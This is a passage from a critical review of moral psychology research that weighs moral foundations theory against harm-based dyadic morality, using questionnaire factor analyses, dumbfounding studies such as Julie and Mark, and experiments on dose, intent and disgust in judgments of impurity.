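In 2013 Graham and colleagues treated equality as a special case of proportional reward rather than a separate foundation, because people who contribute equally should get equal shares. One of them, Ravi Iyer, had already noted that their fairness items were mostly about equality. He had also noted that people often want equality because they care about others, which may not be why they want rewards to match contributions.

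Atari and colleagues accepted the objection and split fairness into *equality* (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and *proportionality* (reward according to merit or contribution). Fiske had separated the two from the start, as keeping things even and trading in proportion. Atari and colleagues argue that each meets the five criteria, citing evidence that both appear in young children, in many cultures and to some extent in other primates.

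They also wrote a new questionnaire. They began with 116 items and cut them to 50 in stages, using samples from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested those 50 on 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each foundation.

If equality and proportionality were one concern, people who scored high on one should also have scored high on the other. Across the 19 countries, the correlation averaged only .21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations ranged from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates.

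This is good evidence that the two scales measure different things, but it's less clear that the difference lies in moral intuition. Although the definition of equality includes equal treatment, none of the six equality items is about that. Four are about money or income, one about resources, and one about sharing rewards equally even when some people worked harder. Someone could strongly object to a judge who favours the rich and still score low. The scale may partly measure economic ideology, since it correlated at .56 with support for redistribution.

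### What the second questionnaire finds

When Atari and colleagues let every item relate to every factor, a six-factor model fitted the pooled answers very well, with a fit score of .979. A stricter model fitted across the countries scored .896, just below the usual minimum. Some items also matched the wrong factor, such as the statement that the human body is a temple with something sacred inside, which was meant to measure purity but was more closely tied to authority.

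Purity was also measured less consistently across countries. To compare average scores between countries, researchers need people with the same level of concern to answer in the same way wherever they live. The other five scales passed a test of this, but about 40% of one set of purity measurements differed too much between countries, and the test allows at most 25%. Atari and colleagues therefore advise caution in comparing countries on purity. Yet one of their most striking findings, that people endorse purity more in countries that differ more culturally from the United States, relies on such a comparison.

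They also tested a broader grouping. Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness *individualizing* foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity *binding* foundations, because they hold groups together. If that division were universal, two categories might cover much of what the five do. The division appeared clearly in American data, but in 16 of the 19 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had two clusters, with care and equality in one and the remaining foundations in the other. Peru also had two, but equality was grouped with purity.

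The single cluster could reflect one underlying moral concern, as a monist might argue, but it could also reflect differences in how readily people agree with statements or how much they want to look good. Agreeing with an item on this questionnaire always raises a score, so either tendency would push all six scores up together.

In *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025) re-analysed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and similarly found support for the six foundations, but only weak support for the two broader groups. The trainees all attended one university and answered in English, so they don't represent Ghanaians in general. Wild and colleagues also describe other studies of the new questionnaire, in which six factors held up in Turkey, but in the United States and Britain loyalty split into loyalty to one's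 group and loyalty to one's nation. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) have published a plan to test the questionnaire on about 1,200 people.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show how many mechanisms produce moral judgments, because factor analysis describes how people differ. Suppose all condemnation came from perceived harm, but some people saw nations as especially vulnerable and others saw God that way. Their answers about loyalty and purity would still form separate factors. Womick and colleagues' four clusters of victims could produce such a pattern. Conversely, two mechanisms could look like one factor if the same strict upbringing strengthened both. The questionnaires also record the values people endorse when asked, while the theory is about rapid intuitions, which may be different.

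So the factor analyses support a modest pluralism. People differ along several moral dimensions, and a single score for "how moral" someone is would miss most of that variation. The number of dimensions depends on the items and the population. Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, read the wider literature similarly. They conclude that the evidence doesn't fully support five or six foundations, but does suggest important differences between norms about harm, fairness and loyalty.

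### The quarrel over modules

Haidt and Joseph described the foundations partly in terms of *modules*, mental mechanisms specialised for particular problems. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had used the word more strictly, for a processor that handles one kind of input and does not use information from the rest of the mind. If the foundations were modules in Fodor's sense, an impure act should activate the purity module but not the care module. Gray and his colleagues argued that the theory fails this test, because people who judge an impure act, such as masturbating to a picture of one's sister, see it as harmful as well as degrading.

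Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied in a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they had in mind something like learning instincts, which generate more specific abilities as a child grows up, and had never proposed sealed modules. They quoted a 2007 chapter in which Haidt and Joseph told readers who disliked modules to think of each foundation as an evolved preparedness to link certain social patterns to certain emotions and motives. Haidt and Joseph insisted only that the mind has some moral structure before experience, which makes people likely to moralize at least five kinds of concern as they grow up.

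The quotation supports them and doesn't rule out an act that seems both impure and harmful. Still, it is understandable that others read the theory as making a stronger claim. *Religion and Morality* (McKay and Whitehouse, 2014), which draws on the theory, describes a prevailing view of morality as "a suite of largely independent mechanisms".

Haidt and his co-authors make the same complaint about dyadic morality. They say its proponents claim that all morality is harm, then test only whether harm is "central", which few pluralists would deny. They do accept that judgments of harm are more common than other moral judgments, at least in Western cultures, and that people imagine victims for acts that have no obvious ones. They also admit that their own writings sometimes gave the impression that all the foundations matter equally in everyday life.

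The weaker version of the theory, which claims only preparedness, is easier to defend but rules out less. In Deutchman and Yang's study of 535 people, participants rated forbidden impure acts about as harmful as forbidden acts from the harm category. This finding would be a problem for a theory of sealed modules but is compatible with preparedness.

Preparedness is compatible with much of dyadic morality. Children might easily learn that groups can be betrayed and bodies defiled, but condemn betrayal and defilement only because they see a victim. The mind would then be prepared to learn about five moral topics but would judge all of them by perceived harm. To rule this out, pluralists need evidence that people condemn disloyal or impure acts without perceiving harm. Haidt's 1993 study of harmless offences was an early attempt to provide it.

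### How long is a list of foundations?

Even if pluralists are right that none of the six foundations reduces to harm, the list is short. If a person's six scores are rounded to whole numbers from 1 to 5, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible profiles, so 14 bits are enough to record one. A profile of 122 foundations would need 284 bits, or about 36 characters of plain text. Moving from one basic concern to six, or even to 122, therefore adds very little to a theory's description length.

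Such a profile helps predict a person's other traits and attitudes. Across 30 other measures, including empathy, religiosity and support for redistribution, Atari and colleagues' six scores accounted for an average of 37% of the variation. But a profile records only how much a person cares about each foundation, such as loyalty. It doesn't specify whether a private flag burning counts as disloyal, or what to do when loyalty and fairness conflict.

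Each foundation may also include many mechanisms. Graham and colleagues treat a foundation as a set of related modules, and they place themselves near the view that the mind contains hundreds or thousands of modules. If each module needed its own description, the theory would be long, and the five foundations would only be headings that organise it. But positing five or six foundations is not by itself evidence of great complexity.

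## Do people condemn acts they believe to be harmless?

Haidt's search for acts that people consider harmless but still condemn began in 1989, during an argument between Shweder and Turiel. Shweder and his colleagues had reported that people in Bhubaneswar treated rules about food and clothing as moral rules. Turiel and his colleagues replied that people there might think breaking the rules did harm. Many believed, for example, that a widow who ate fish would give in to sexual desire and offend her dead husband's spirit. To answer this objection, Haidt had to ask people directly whether an act hurt anyone.

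### The interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) interviewed 360 people in three cities: Recife, in the poor north-east of Brazil; Porto Alegre, in its wealthy south; and Philadelphia. Each city's sample had 60 people of higher social class and 60 of lower class, and half of each group were adults and half were children aged 10 to 12. The higher-class adults were university students. The lower-class adults included people walking past a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, night-school students in Recife, and maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre.

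Adults heard five stories about private acts, which were meant to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then gets too busy to go. A family cooks and eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister secretly kiss each other passionately on the mouth. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Children did not hear the chicken story, and the Philadelphia school board also refused to let public-school pupils hear the one about the siblings. Those pupils instead heard about a boy who makes himself vomit so he can eat more candy.

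For comparison, everyone also heard about a girl who hurts a boy by pushing him off a swing, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats with his hands.

After each story, the interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone, and if so who and how. They also asked whether seeing it would bother the participant. To test whether the participant took a moral view of the act, they asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right for another country to have this custom.

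Most adults saw the five acts as harmless, except for the siblings' kissing, which 59% thought might harm someone. Adults named a possible victim in 38% of cases, usually the person who did the act, who might feel guilty or fall ill. They named someone else in only 13% of cases. The dog, the siblings and the chicken each bothered more than two-thirds of adults, while the flag and the promise bothered about 40%.

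Haidt and colleagues then excluded every case in which a participant saw any harm or was not bothered. The table shows the remaining answers.

| Group | Adults: stop or punish | Adults: wrong in any country | Children: stop or punish | Children: wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 65% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Recife, higher class | 47% | 33% | 91% | 85% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 60% | 79% | 51% | 89% |
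| Porto Alegre, higher class | 41% | 28% | 52% | 72% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 78% | 60% | 79% | 79% |
| Philadelphia, higher class | 16% | 10% | 31% | 35% |

Among adults, answers differed more by class than by country. Students in Philadelphia answered more like students in Brazil than like poorer adults in their own city. The classes also differed in education and, in Philadelphia and Recife, in race, so it is hard to tell what about class mattered. But the adult groups did not differ reliably in how much harm they saw, so perceived harm doesn't obviously explain the class gap.

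The children's answers are weaker evidence. Among lower-class children in Recife, 87% said that ignoring a uniform rule was wrong in any country, and 80% said the same of eating with one's hands, even after interviewers explained that countries may have different customs. Because these children condemned nearly everything, we learn little from their condemning the acts with the flag and the chicken. The lower-class adults in Philadelphia are much stronger evidence. Only 10% of them called ignoring the uniform rule wrong in any country, but 57% said this of eating the dog and 87% of what the man did with the chicken. They could tell a convention from a moral rule, and most treated these acts as moral violations.

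Participants' explanations fit this pattern. The Philadelphia students appealed to harm, rights or freedom of choice in 59% of their explanations, while lower-class adults in Recife did so in only 15%. Many people restated the rule, for instance that you're not supposed to cut up the flag, though one child hesitantly suggested a possible harm, that the flag might clog the drain.

Haidt and colleagues also compared how well seeing harm in an act and being bothered by it predicted condemnation. In seven groups that mostly condemned the acts, people's answers about being bothered matched their answers about whether the act was wrong in any country in 70% of cases, and their answers about harm did so in 56%. In four mostly permissive groups, the figures were 55% for bother and 66% for harm. The researchers concluded that harm was closely tied to moral judgment only in the permissive groups.

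This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because answers can match by chance. The condemning groups thought about 76% of the acts were wrong in any country, felt bothered by roughly two-thirds of them and saw harm in about 40%. If those answers were unrelated, bother would have matched condemnation about 59% of the time, and harm would have matched it about 45% of the time. Both matched condemnation about 11 points more often than chance would predict, and a similar calculation roughly accounts for the gap in the permissive groups. The case against harm as the explanation for condemnation therefore depends on the people in the table, who said that an act hurt nobody but still condemned it.

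### What did participants mean by "hurt"?

Those people may have seen harm that the question didn't cover. The philosopher De Villiers-Botha (2019), in *Haidt et al.'s Case for Moral Pluralism Revisited*, points out that the interviewers asked whether "anyone" was "hurt". People often use "hurt" just for physical injury and wounded feelings, and the swing story, which came first in every interview, would have encouraged that reading. "Anyone" suggests an individual, so a participant who believed the act injured God or the community could have answered no. So could someone who thought breaking shared rules weakens an order everybody depends on.

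Some participants did understand the question broadly. When asked about the flag, 12% of adults named a victim other than the woman, mostly "the country", and a few said the flag itself was hurt. For the broken promise, 11% named someone other than the son, mostly the mother's spirit. The wording may still have discouraged others from naming unusual victims, but nobody can tell how many because the interviewers never asked about God or the community. The objection weakens the study considerably, though it doesn't prove that these people saw harm.

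De Villiers-Botha also suggests, less convincingly, that participants may have counted offence as a harm. The interviewers had asked them to imagine seeing the act, so those who found it offensive could have thought of themselves as its victims. But the acts bothered the Philadelphia students in 65% of cases, more often than they bothered any group of Brazilian adults, and those students condemned them least. De Villiers-Botha can answer that the students had absorbed a liberal tradition in which offence isn't harm, but nobody measured whether they had.

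Counting offence as harm would also weaken the theory it is meant to defend. Schein and Gray argue that people tolerate someone spitting into their own soup because the act has no victim. They could not argue this if a disgusted onlooker counted as a victim.

### Julie and Mark

Another way to test whether condemnation depends on harm is to argue with people until they run out of harms to mention. Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy tried this in 2000 with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex while on holiday together. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it and feel closer afterwards, but they decide to keep it secret and not do it again.

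Students who objected usually mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, and the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. At the start, 20% said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the rest said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt and his co-authors called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means keeping a moral judgment without being able to give reasons for it. Haidt thought the judgment came from a flash of revulsion and that people came up with the reasons afterward.

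In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that students still believed there was harm after they stopped mentioning it. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83). They mostly doubted that the relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

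They then interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. An interviewer told most of these 21 that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and none of them changed their verdict. Most withdrew reasons they had given earlier, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's standards they looked dumbfounded, but when Royzman and colleagues asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Several explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

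This is a serious problem for the original interviews. It also shows how hard it is to create a harmless wrong by stipulation, since people use what they know about families to judge a story about a family. They may also reasonably object to a risk, as they would to drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who had no reason left to condemn the act. Over several weeks, 53 students judged the story, said whether they believed its claims about harm, and chose between two principles: that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone, or that it is wrong even if it doesn't. Only 14 accepted both that the siblings did no harm and that harmless acts are acceptable. Yet four of the 14 had said that the act was not OK. After interviews about this inconsistency, only one still personally disapproved and couldn't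 or wouldn't resolve it. The researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

That figure doesn't support harm monism, because students counted as dumbfounded only if they rejected the principle that harmless violations can be wrong, and 42% of the sample accepted it. The students who accepted it had a reason to condemn Julie and Mark that didn't depend on harm in this case. When asked why they held the principle, about 71% of them mentioned bad consequences in general, so they may have based the rule on harm without seeing harm in this act.

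Royzman and colleagues also gave the flag story to 26 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Only 27% thought the woman had done wrong, and they talked about respect for a symbol of the nation's history. A pluralist would say that these students condemned her for disrespect, and were neither dumbfounded nor worried about a victim.

### Is dumbfounding real?

Later researchers have found dumbfounding more often than Royzman did, though less often than Haidt. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) report that 20% of participants in one computer-based study and 16% in another admitted they had no reason. Including people who only declared the act wrong raised the figures to 32% and 24%. Researchers disagree about whether to include them, because "it's just wrong" could be a failure to find a reason or a short statement of a principle.

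In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues object to how Royzman excluded people, because agreeing with a reason doesn't show that one's judgment came from it. They imagine a man who turns down a swim because getting changed is too much effort. When a friend adds that the beach will be crowded, he says "exactly", even though the crowd wasn't why he said no.

The researchers gave the incest story to 110 people, and 20 said it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either a harm-based or a norm-based reason, as Royzman had, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only people who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words, 52 remained and eight were dumbfounded. Of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act, 12 had endorsed one of the supposed reasons for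 condemning it, so endorsement is a poor guide to what drives a judgment.

But short written answers are a poor guide to people's reasons too, because people may have a worry about families that they don't think to write down. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates, and dumbfounding seems to be a real but minority response.

Other explanations involve neither hidden harm nor revulsion. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose that people learn to classify some acts as wrong through repetition, without discussing why. Taboos are the obvious case, because people avoid talking about them. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people could more easily justify a harsh view of someone's character than of a harmless but offensive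 act. Some people who condemn the man with the chicken may mainly be thinking about what kind of person would do that.

Dumbfounding is an indirect test of whether people condemn acts they believe to be harmless. Someone can run out of reasons while still sensing harm, and someone with a clear principle about loyalty can condemn an act they consider harmless and explain why.

### Victims in victimless acts

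Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward argued in 2014 that people automatically see victims in acts designed to have none. Their five studies used acts such as masturbating to a picture of one's dead sister, having sex with a corpse and covering a Bible with feces. The first tested whether people thought such acts had victims. The second and third tested whether the acts brought harm to mind, and the last two tested whether they made people perceive more suffering.

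Schein, Goranson and Gray (2015) note in *The uncensored truth about morality* that participants rated the acts as harmful, especially when they had to answer quickly. The researchers argue that if people invented harm only to defend a verdict, they should have reported less of it when they had little time. After reading about such acts, people also saw more sadness in children's faces but did not judge the children more negatively in other ways, which suggests that the effect was specific to suffering.

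The result under time pressure is good evidence against the idea that perceived harm is always a deliberate excuse. It fits poorly with Haidt's description of his students searching for one harm after another. Giving reasons does seem to take effort, though. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that people could become less likely to offer reasons when they had something else to keep in mind. Sensing harm may well be different from being able to explain it.

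The evidence from faces is weaker. The children in the pictures had nothing to do with the Bible, and a reader could be quicker to notice sadness in them without believing that desecrating the Bible made anyone suffer. Some of the acts also have plausible victims, such as the dead person's family when the act involves a corpse.

The ratings and the 1993 interviews also measure different things. A vague sense of harm is enough to move a harmfulness rating above zero, while the 1993 interviewers asked who was hurt and how. A person could have that vague sense, fail to find a victim when asked, and sincerely conclude that there was none. If the person still condemns the act, a theory of quick intuitions can explain how the judgment started, but not why the person keeps it after concluding that nobody was hurt.

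### Which comes first?

The 2014 studies were about dyadic completion, so even if they fully succeed, they don't show what made the act seem wrong in the first place. Haidt and colleagues had included much the same step in their 1993 model, in which feelings such as disgust can also produce condemnation on their own. The two camps disagree here about whether condemnation can begin without harm, which evidence of completion alone can't settle.

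Royzman's results have the same limitation. In the third study, doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted disapproval far better than disgust did, and disgust didn't reliably improve the prediction once those doubts were included. But the students had judged the act four weeks before anyone asked about the relationship. As Royzman and colleagues acknowledge, they may have expected the relationship to suffer because they already thought the sex was wrong. The first study partly avoids this problem because nobody asked those 24 students whether the act was wrong, though they could easily have judged it privately.

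Some people also expected harm without condemning the act. In the second study, five of the seven students who did not disapprove still couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. They may have thought the siblings were entitled to take the risk, or that the damage would be too slight to matter.

### Can the theory lose?

According to Schein and colleagues, "No one ever says 'It's harmless and wrong'", but many of the people Haidt interviewed came very close to saying that. A defender of dyadic morality could reply that these people may have had in mind a victim such as God, or sensed a harm that they didn't report. Either could be true of a particular person. But if a yes to the question about harm supports the theory, and a no means only that the harm was hidden, then no answer could count against the theory.

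Schein and colleagues defend their broad notion of harm by saying that harm is "in the eye of the beholder", and they accuse pluralists of recognising only direct physical suffering. They are right that a researcher shouldn't overrule a Brahman who believes that a father's soul will suffer. The Brahman has identified a victim and an injury, and one can ask whether the condemnation would weaken without the belief. But this doesn't justify a researcher in supplying a victim whom the participant has denied. De Villiers-Botha, whose critique of the 1993 study helps the monists, makes a similar complaint that their definition of harm relies on the undefined word "damage".

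Pluralists can also explain away contrary evidence. Haidt and colleagues warned that references to harm may be "red herrings", which people produce without knowing what caused their judgment. That is sometimes true, as the child worried about the drain suggests. But pluralism becomes impossible to refute if pluralists dismiss every harm that people mention, just as monism does if monists find harm in every denial of it.

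A fair test would settle in advance who can be a victim and what counts as damage, then change people's beliefs about the damage while keeping the offence the same. Pratt and colleagues did something like this for illness by varying Jordan's contagiousness and boils separately. The studies of flags, chickens and siblings don't separate damage from offence as cleanly. Until someone runs such a test on those cases, the 1993 interviews remain fairly good evidence that people can condemn an act without believing, when asked, that it hurts anyone, but much weaker evidence that no sense of harm was involved.

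## Are impurity and harm judged in different ways?

Because people may sense harm that they don't report, researchers also study what makes moral judgments harsher or milder. If people condemn incest because it seems harmful, more damage or clearer intent should make it seem worse, much as they do for assault. Most of this research compares harm with purity, because purity is the concern that harm seems least able to explain. Betrayal and cheating usually wrong somebody, but it is hard to identify a victim in purity violations such as a man eating his dead dog.

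### A drop or a teaspoon

Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested whether the amount of wrongdoing matters as much for impurity as it does for harm. They started from research on contamination, which found that people hate the idea of wearing an unsavoury person's old sweater even after a thorough wash, as if any trace of the owner were enough to spoil it. They predicted that a little impurity would likewise seem almost as wrong as a lot.

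The studies paired harmful acts with impure ones and varied the dose of both in the same way. In one pair, a person starves a goat or has sex with one, either once or frequently. The third study used very small doses. One person pricks a colleague with a knife and draws a drop or a teaspoon of blood, while another pours a drop or a teaspoon of sterile urine into a colleague's drink. In all, 426 American adults rated how wrong such acts were, from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points the higher dose added.

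| Study | Adults | Harmful acts | Impure acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 (very small doses) | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

The higher dose raised wrongness ratings by two to four times as many points for harm as for impurity. The two sets of acts were judged about equally wrong overall, so the difference can't be explained by the impure acts being milder. But a higher dose also made impure acts seem somewhat worse, and Rottman and Young allow that the difference may be one of degree.

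The cause of this difference is less clear. The same change in wording may not change what makes each act wrong by the same amount. One pair compared giving somebody a tiny or a huge bruise with building a tiny or a huge house on sacred ground. Building a huge house there may be no more sacrilegious than building a tiny one, even though a huge bruise is a worse injury than a tiny one. Dose also matters little for some harms. Killing a man with ten bullets is not much worse than killing him with one, because he dies either way. A defender of dyadic morality could say that people perceive little additional harm from the extra urine, so the theory predicts that they will condemn it only slightly more. Rottman and Young collected ratings of harm in their second and third studies, but they averaged them across high and low doses when relating them to the effect of dose, so their analysis doesn't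 test this reply.

If impurity itself makes people less sensitive to dose, dose should matter least for the acts that seem most impure. The second study fit this prediction, with a correlation of −.69 between how impure an act seemed and how much dose mattered across the 16 acts. In the third study, which used new acts, the correlation was only −.12. Something other than impurity may therefore explain the difference between the two sets of stories.

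### Accidental incest

The other main difference concerns intent. In 2011 Liane Young, who also worked on the dose studies, and Rebecca Saxe reported that ignorance excuses harm more than it excuses impurity. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* repeated one of their experiments with 400 people instead of 80. Each person read one of four stories in which Sam poisons a cousin or has sex with a long-lost sibling, either knowingly or unknowingly, and rated how wrong Sam's action was from 1 to 7.

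Not knowing excused Sam in both cases, but considerably more for the poisoning. The difference was somewhat larger than in the original experiment (partial η² = .11, compared with .07), although effects from small studies often shrink in replications. This is good evidence that people respond differently to these two stories. But the experiment used only one story about harm and one about purity, so it can't show that the difference extends to other harmful and impure acts.

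A 2016 study by Chakroff and colleagues used far more stories, 24 about physical harm and 24 about incest or eating taboo substances. They found the same pattern in people's judgments. They also scanned participants' brains and reported that activity encoded information about intent for harmful acts but not for impure ones. The scans support the claim that people process intent differently in the two cases, but they can't establish that people have a separate concern for purity. Anything that draws attention away from intent, such as a bizarre story, could presumably produce a similar result.

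More recent studies conflict with these findings. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), a review of when people consider a wrongdoer's mind, cites two studies, from 2020 and 2022, in which researchers gave matching information about intent for disgusting and harmful acts. Intent mattered equally for both. It also mattered equally in Iran, where purity is an important part of morality. Kupfer worked on two of these three studies, so the results need independent support. Still, they suggest that the earlier difference may have come partly from how researchers wrote the stories.

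Kupfer and colleagues also point out that moral judgments depend on intent, while feelings may not. Someone who sees a stabbing will be horrified even if it was an accident, but will judge the person holding the knife very differently if it was deliberate. Similarly, people may find accidental incest disgusting without judging it wrong. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain the replication, in which people were asked about wrongness rather than disgust.

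If the early findings are right, people pay less attention to both intent and dose when they judge impurity than when they judge harm. For purity, Rottman and Young's results fit the view that what matters most is whether someone committed an impure act at all. They count against another possibility the two had considered, that people who care less about intentions make up for it by caring more about outcomes.

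### Impure or just weird?

Kurt Gray and his co-author Keeney argued in 2015 that the stories used to study purity are weirder and less severe than those used to study harm. If so, researchers who compare murder with eating pizza off a corpse may learn how people judge strange acts but little about purity. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review Gray co-wrote, reports that the differences between harm and purity disappear when studies control for weirdness and severity.

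Weirdness could affect how much both intent and dose matter to people's judgments. A bizarre story may take up so much attention that people fail to consider what Sam knew. And having sex with a goat is so rare that doing it once may tell people most of what they want to know about someone's character. Rottman and Young have some evidence against this last explanation from a pilot study, in which dose affected judgments of character about equally for harm and impurity.

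Rottman and Young matched their acts for severity but deliberately did not match them for weirdness. They cite Graham's reply to Gray and Keeney to support the view that seeming unnatural is part of what makes an act impure. If so, controlling for weirdness would remove part of the impurity they wanted to study.

Both sides have a point, and more matching won't settle the dispute if they disagree about what counts as a fair match. Studying weird harms and familiar impurities would help more. Suppose a man slaps strangers with a frozen fish. If people paid unusually little attention to how often he did it, or whether he meant to, weirdness would be enough to explain the results without appealing to purity. If familiar offences such as using pornography or visiting prostitutes produced the usual results for purity, weirdness could not be the whole explanation.

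*Moral Pluralism* describes a 2017 study by Chakroff and colleagues that compared harmful acts, such as hitting someone over the head with a textbook, with equally weird impure acts, such as sucking one's sister's fingers one by one. People still expected the two kinds of wrongdoer to behave differently. So weirdness doesn't explain every difference in how people judge harm and impurity, though the study did not test dose or intent.

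The stories also differ in who bears the consequences. In Rottman and Young's first two studies, every harmful act affects or endangers another person or an animal. Many of the impure acts involve a corpse, a consenting adult or only the wrongdoer, as when someone uses heroin. Comparing harm with impurity therefore partly means comparing what people do to others with what they do to themselves. To separate these, researchers would need to include harm to oneself, such as self-starvation, and impurity imposed on others, such as the urine in the drink. Rottman and Young's third study included more impure acts imposed on others, and the gap between harm and impurity was only about half as large as in the first two. But the doses were also much smaller, which could account for the change.

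### What counts as purity?

*The Problem of Purity* also questions whether purity is one thing that these experiments can study. It examines 158 papers published between 1990 and 2019 and finds about nine meanings of "purity": avoiding disease, keeping to the natural order, chastity, avoiding what is disgusting, self-control, being moral in general, having pure thoughts, protecting the soul and respecting God. The average paper combined three or four of these in its definition, and in 116 papers the definition didn't fully match what the researchers measured. The things psychologists have counted as impure include selling one's soul, having an untidy home and deliberately wearing unmatched clothes.

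In about three-quarters of the papers, the definition of purity explicitly or implicitly contrasted it with harm. This is a serious problem for pluralists, because a category for whatever seems wrong but not obviously harmful will contain very different acts. A finding about incest may not apply to graffiti on a church. Researchers can also defend almost any claim about purity by switching to another meaning when the evidence goes against them.

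But a list of inconsistent definitions doesn't show that purity is really harm. If the nine meanings correspond to several distinct concerns, splitting purity up could make morality more plural. The review itself suggests dividing purity into avoidance of pathogens, a group's assumptions about proper behaviour, indirect harms and signals of willingness to cooperate. Only indirect harm is obviously a kind of harm. To defend monism, Gray and his co-authors need to show that people condemn acts in the other three categories because they see those acts as harmful.

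### When two ratings rise together

Monists also point out that people who see an act as impure usually see it as harmful. *The Problem of Purity* cites some research in which ratings of impurity and harm correlated at more than .86, and another study in which they correlated at .89. In one comparison, people even rated acts from the harm category as more impure than acts from the purity category. The review concludes that harm and impurity "seem not to be distinct constructs".

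Two different things can be highly correlated. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to read better, because both increase with age. Among eight-year-olds alone, the correlation would be small. The overall badness of an act could play the same role as age. Murder is worse than gossip in nearly every respect, so people may rate it higher on almost any negative scale.

Choosing acts that differ less in general badness can greatly reduce the correlation between harm and impurity ratings. Suppose each rating is the sum of an act's general badness and something specific to harm or to impurity. If general badness accounts for 89% of the variance in each rating and the specific parts are unrelated, the ratings will correlate at .89. If researchers then choose acts with a twentieth of the variance in general badness but the same variance in the specific parts, the correlation falls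 to 4.45 / (4.45 + 11), or about .29, although people are judging in the same way as before.

The correlation between harmfulness and impurity depends on which acts a study includes, so no single figure, whether .06 or .89, describes it in general. In Rottman and Young's second study, the correlation was just .06 across 16 acts, and across the acts in their third study it was .45. They had picked half of the acts for being harmful and half for being impure, which would lower the correlation, whereas a list running from gossip to murder would raise it. Graham similarly argued that including extreme harms such as murder and genocide leads people to focus on harm more than they otherwise would.

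Even a correlation of .89 leaves about a fifth of the variation unshared (1 − .89² = .21). That could be enough for impurity to influence some judgments independently of harm.

According to *The Problem of Purity*, ratings that use words such as "impure" often correlate with ratings of immorality at more than .87, so many people may use these words simply to mean "bad". If they do, the ratings are a poor measure of concern about purity, and their correlation with harm is weak evidence about whether such a concern exists.

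### Calming the body

Haidt and other pluralists have linked purity especially closely to disgust, which they treat as a gut feeling. Gray and colleagues tested the importance of bodily arousal in the main experiment behind their affective harm account. They gave 43 young adults 40 milligrams of propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline, and gave 47 others a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had taken which. Heart measurements confirmed that the drug had reduced arousal.

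About two hours later, participants rated how immoral, harmful and gross various acts were. They also rated whether each act had a victim, because people may call an act "harmful" in a symbolic sense. Answers about harmfulness and victims correlated at only about .3, which is surprisingly low for a theory that defines harm as damage to a victim. Gray and colleagues nevertheless averaged the two into one score for perceived harm.

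Their main analysis covered seven everyday wrongs, such as stealing from a neighbour, and three impure acts: having sex with a corpse, rubbing feces on a Bible and eating a dog after it dies. The table gives standardized coefficients, which show how strongly each rating predicted immorality with the other held constant.

| Group | Everyday acts: harm | Everyday acts: grossness | Impure acts: harm | Impure acts: grossness |
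|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | .34 | .20 | .24 | .74 |
| Propranolol | .37 | .29 | .37 | .47 |

The drug did not directly make people condemn the acts less, which counts against the idea that bodily arousal drives condemnation. It did reduce the weight of grossness in judgments of the impure acts, from .74 to .47. That result is fragile because it barely reached statistical significance (p = .048) and covers only three acts. Gray and colleagues had also chosen their sample size for a different study of stress.

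They emphasise that harm predicted immorality in all four cases. But in the placebo group, the perceived grossness of the impure acts predicted condemnation about three times as strongly as their perceived harm did. For these acts, grossness also predicted perceived harm (.52), while harm barely predicted grossness (.04). These are associations between ratings, so they don't show which came first. Still, they are roughly what we would expect if Haidt were right that people feel revulsion first and find the harm afterwards.

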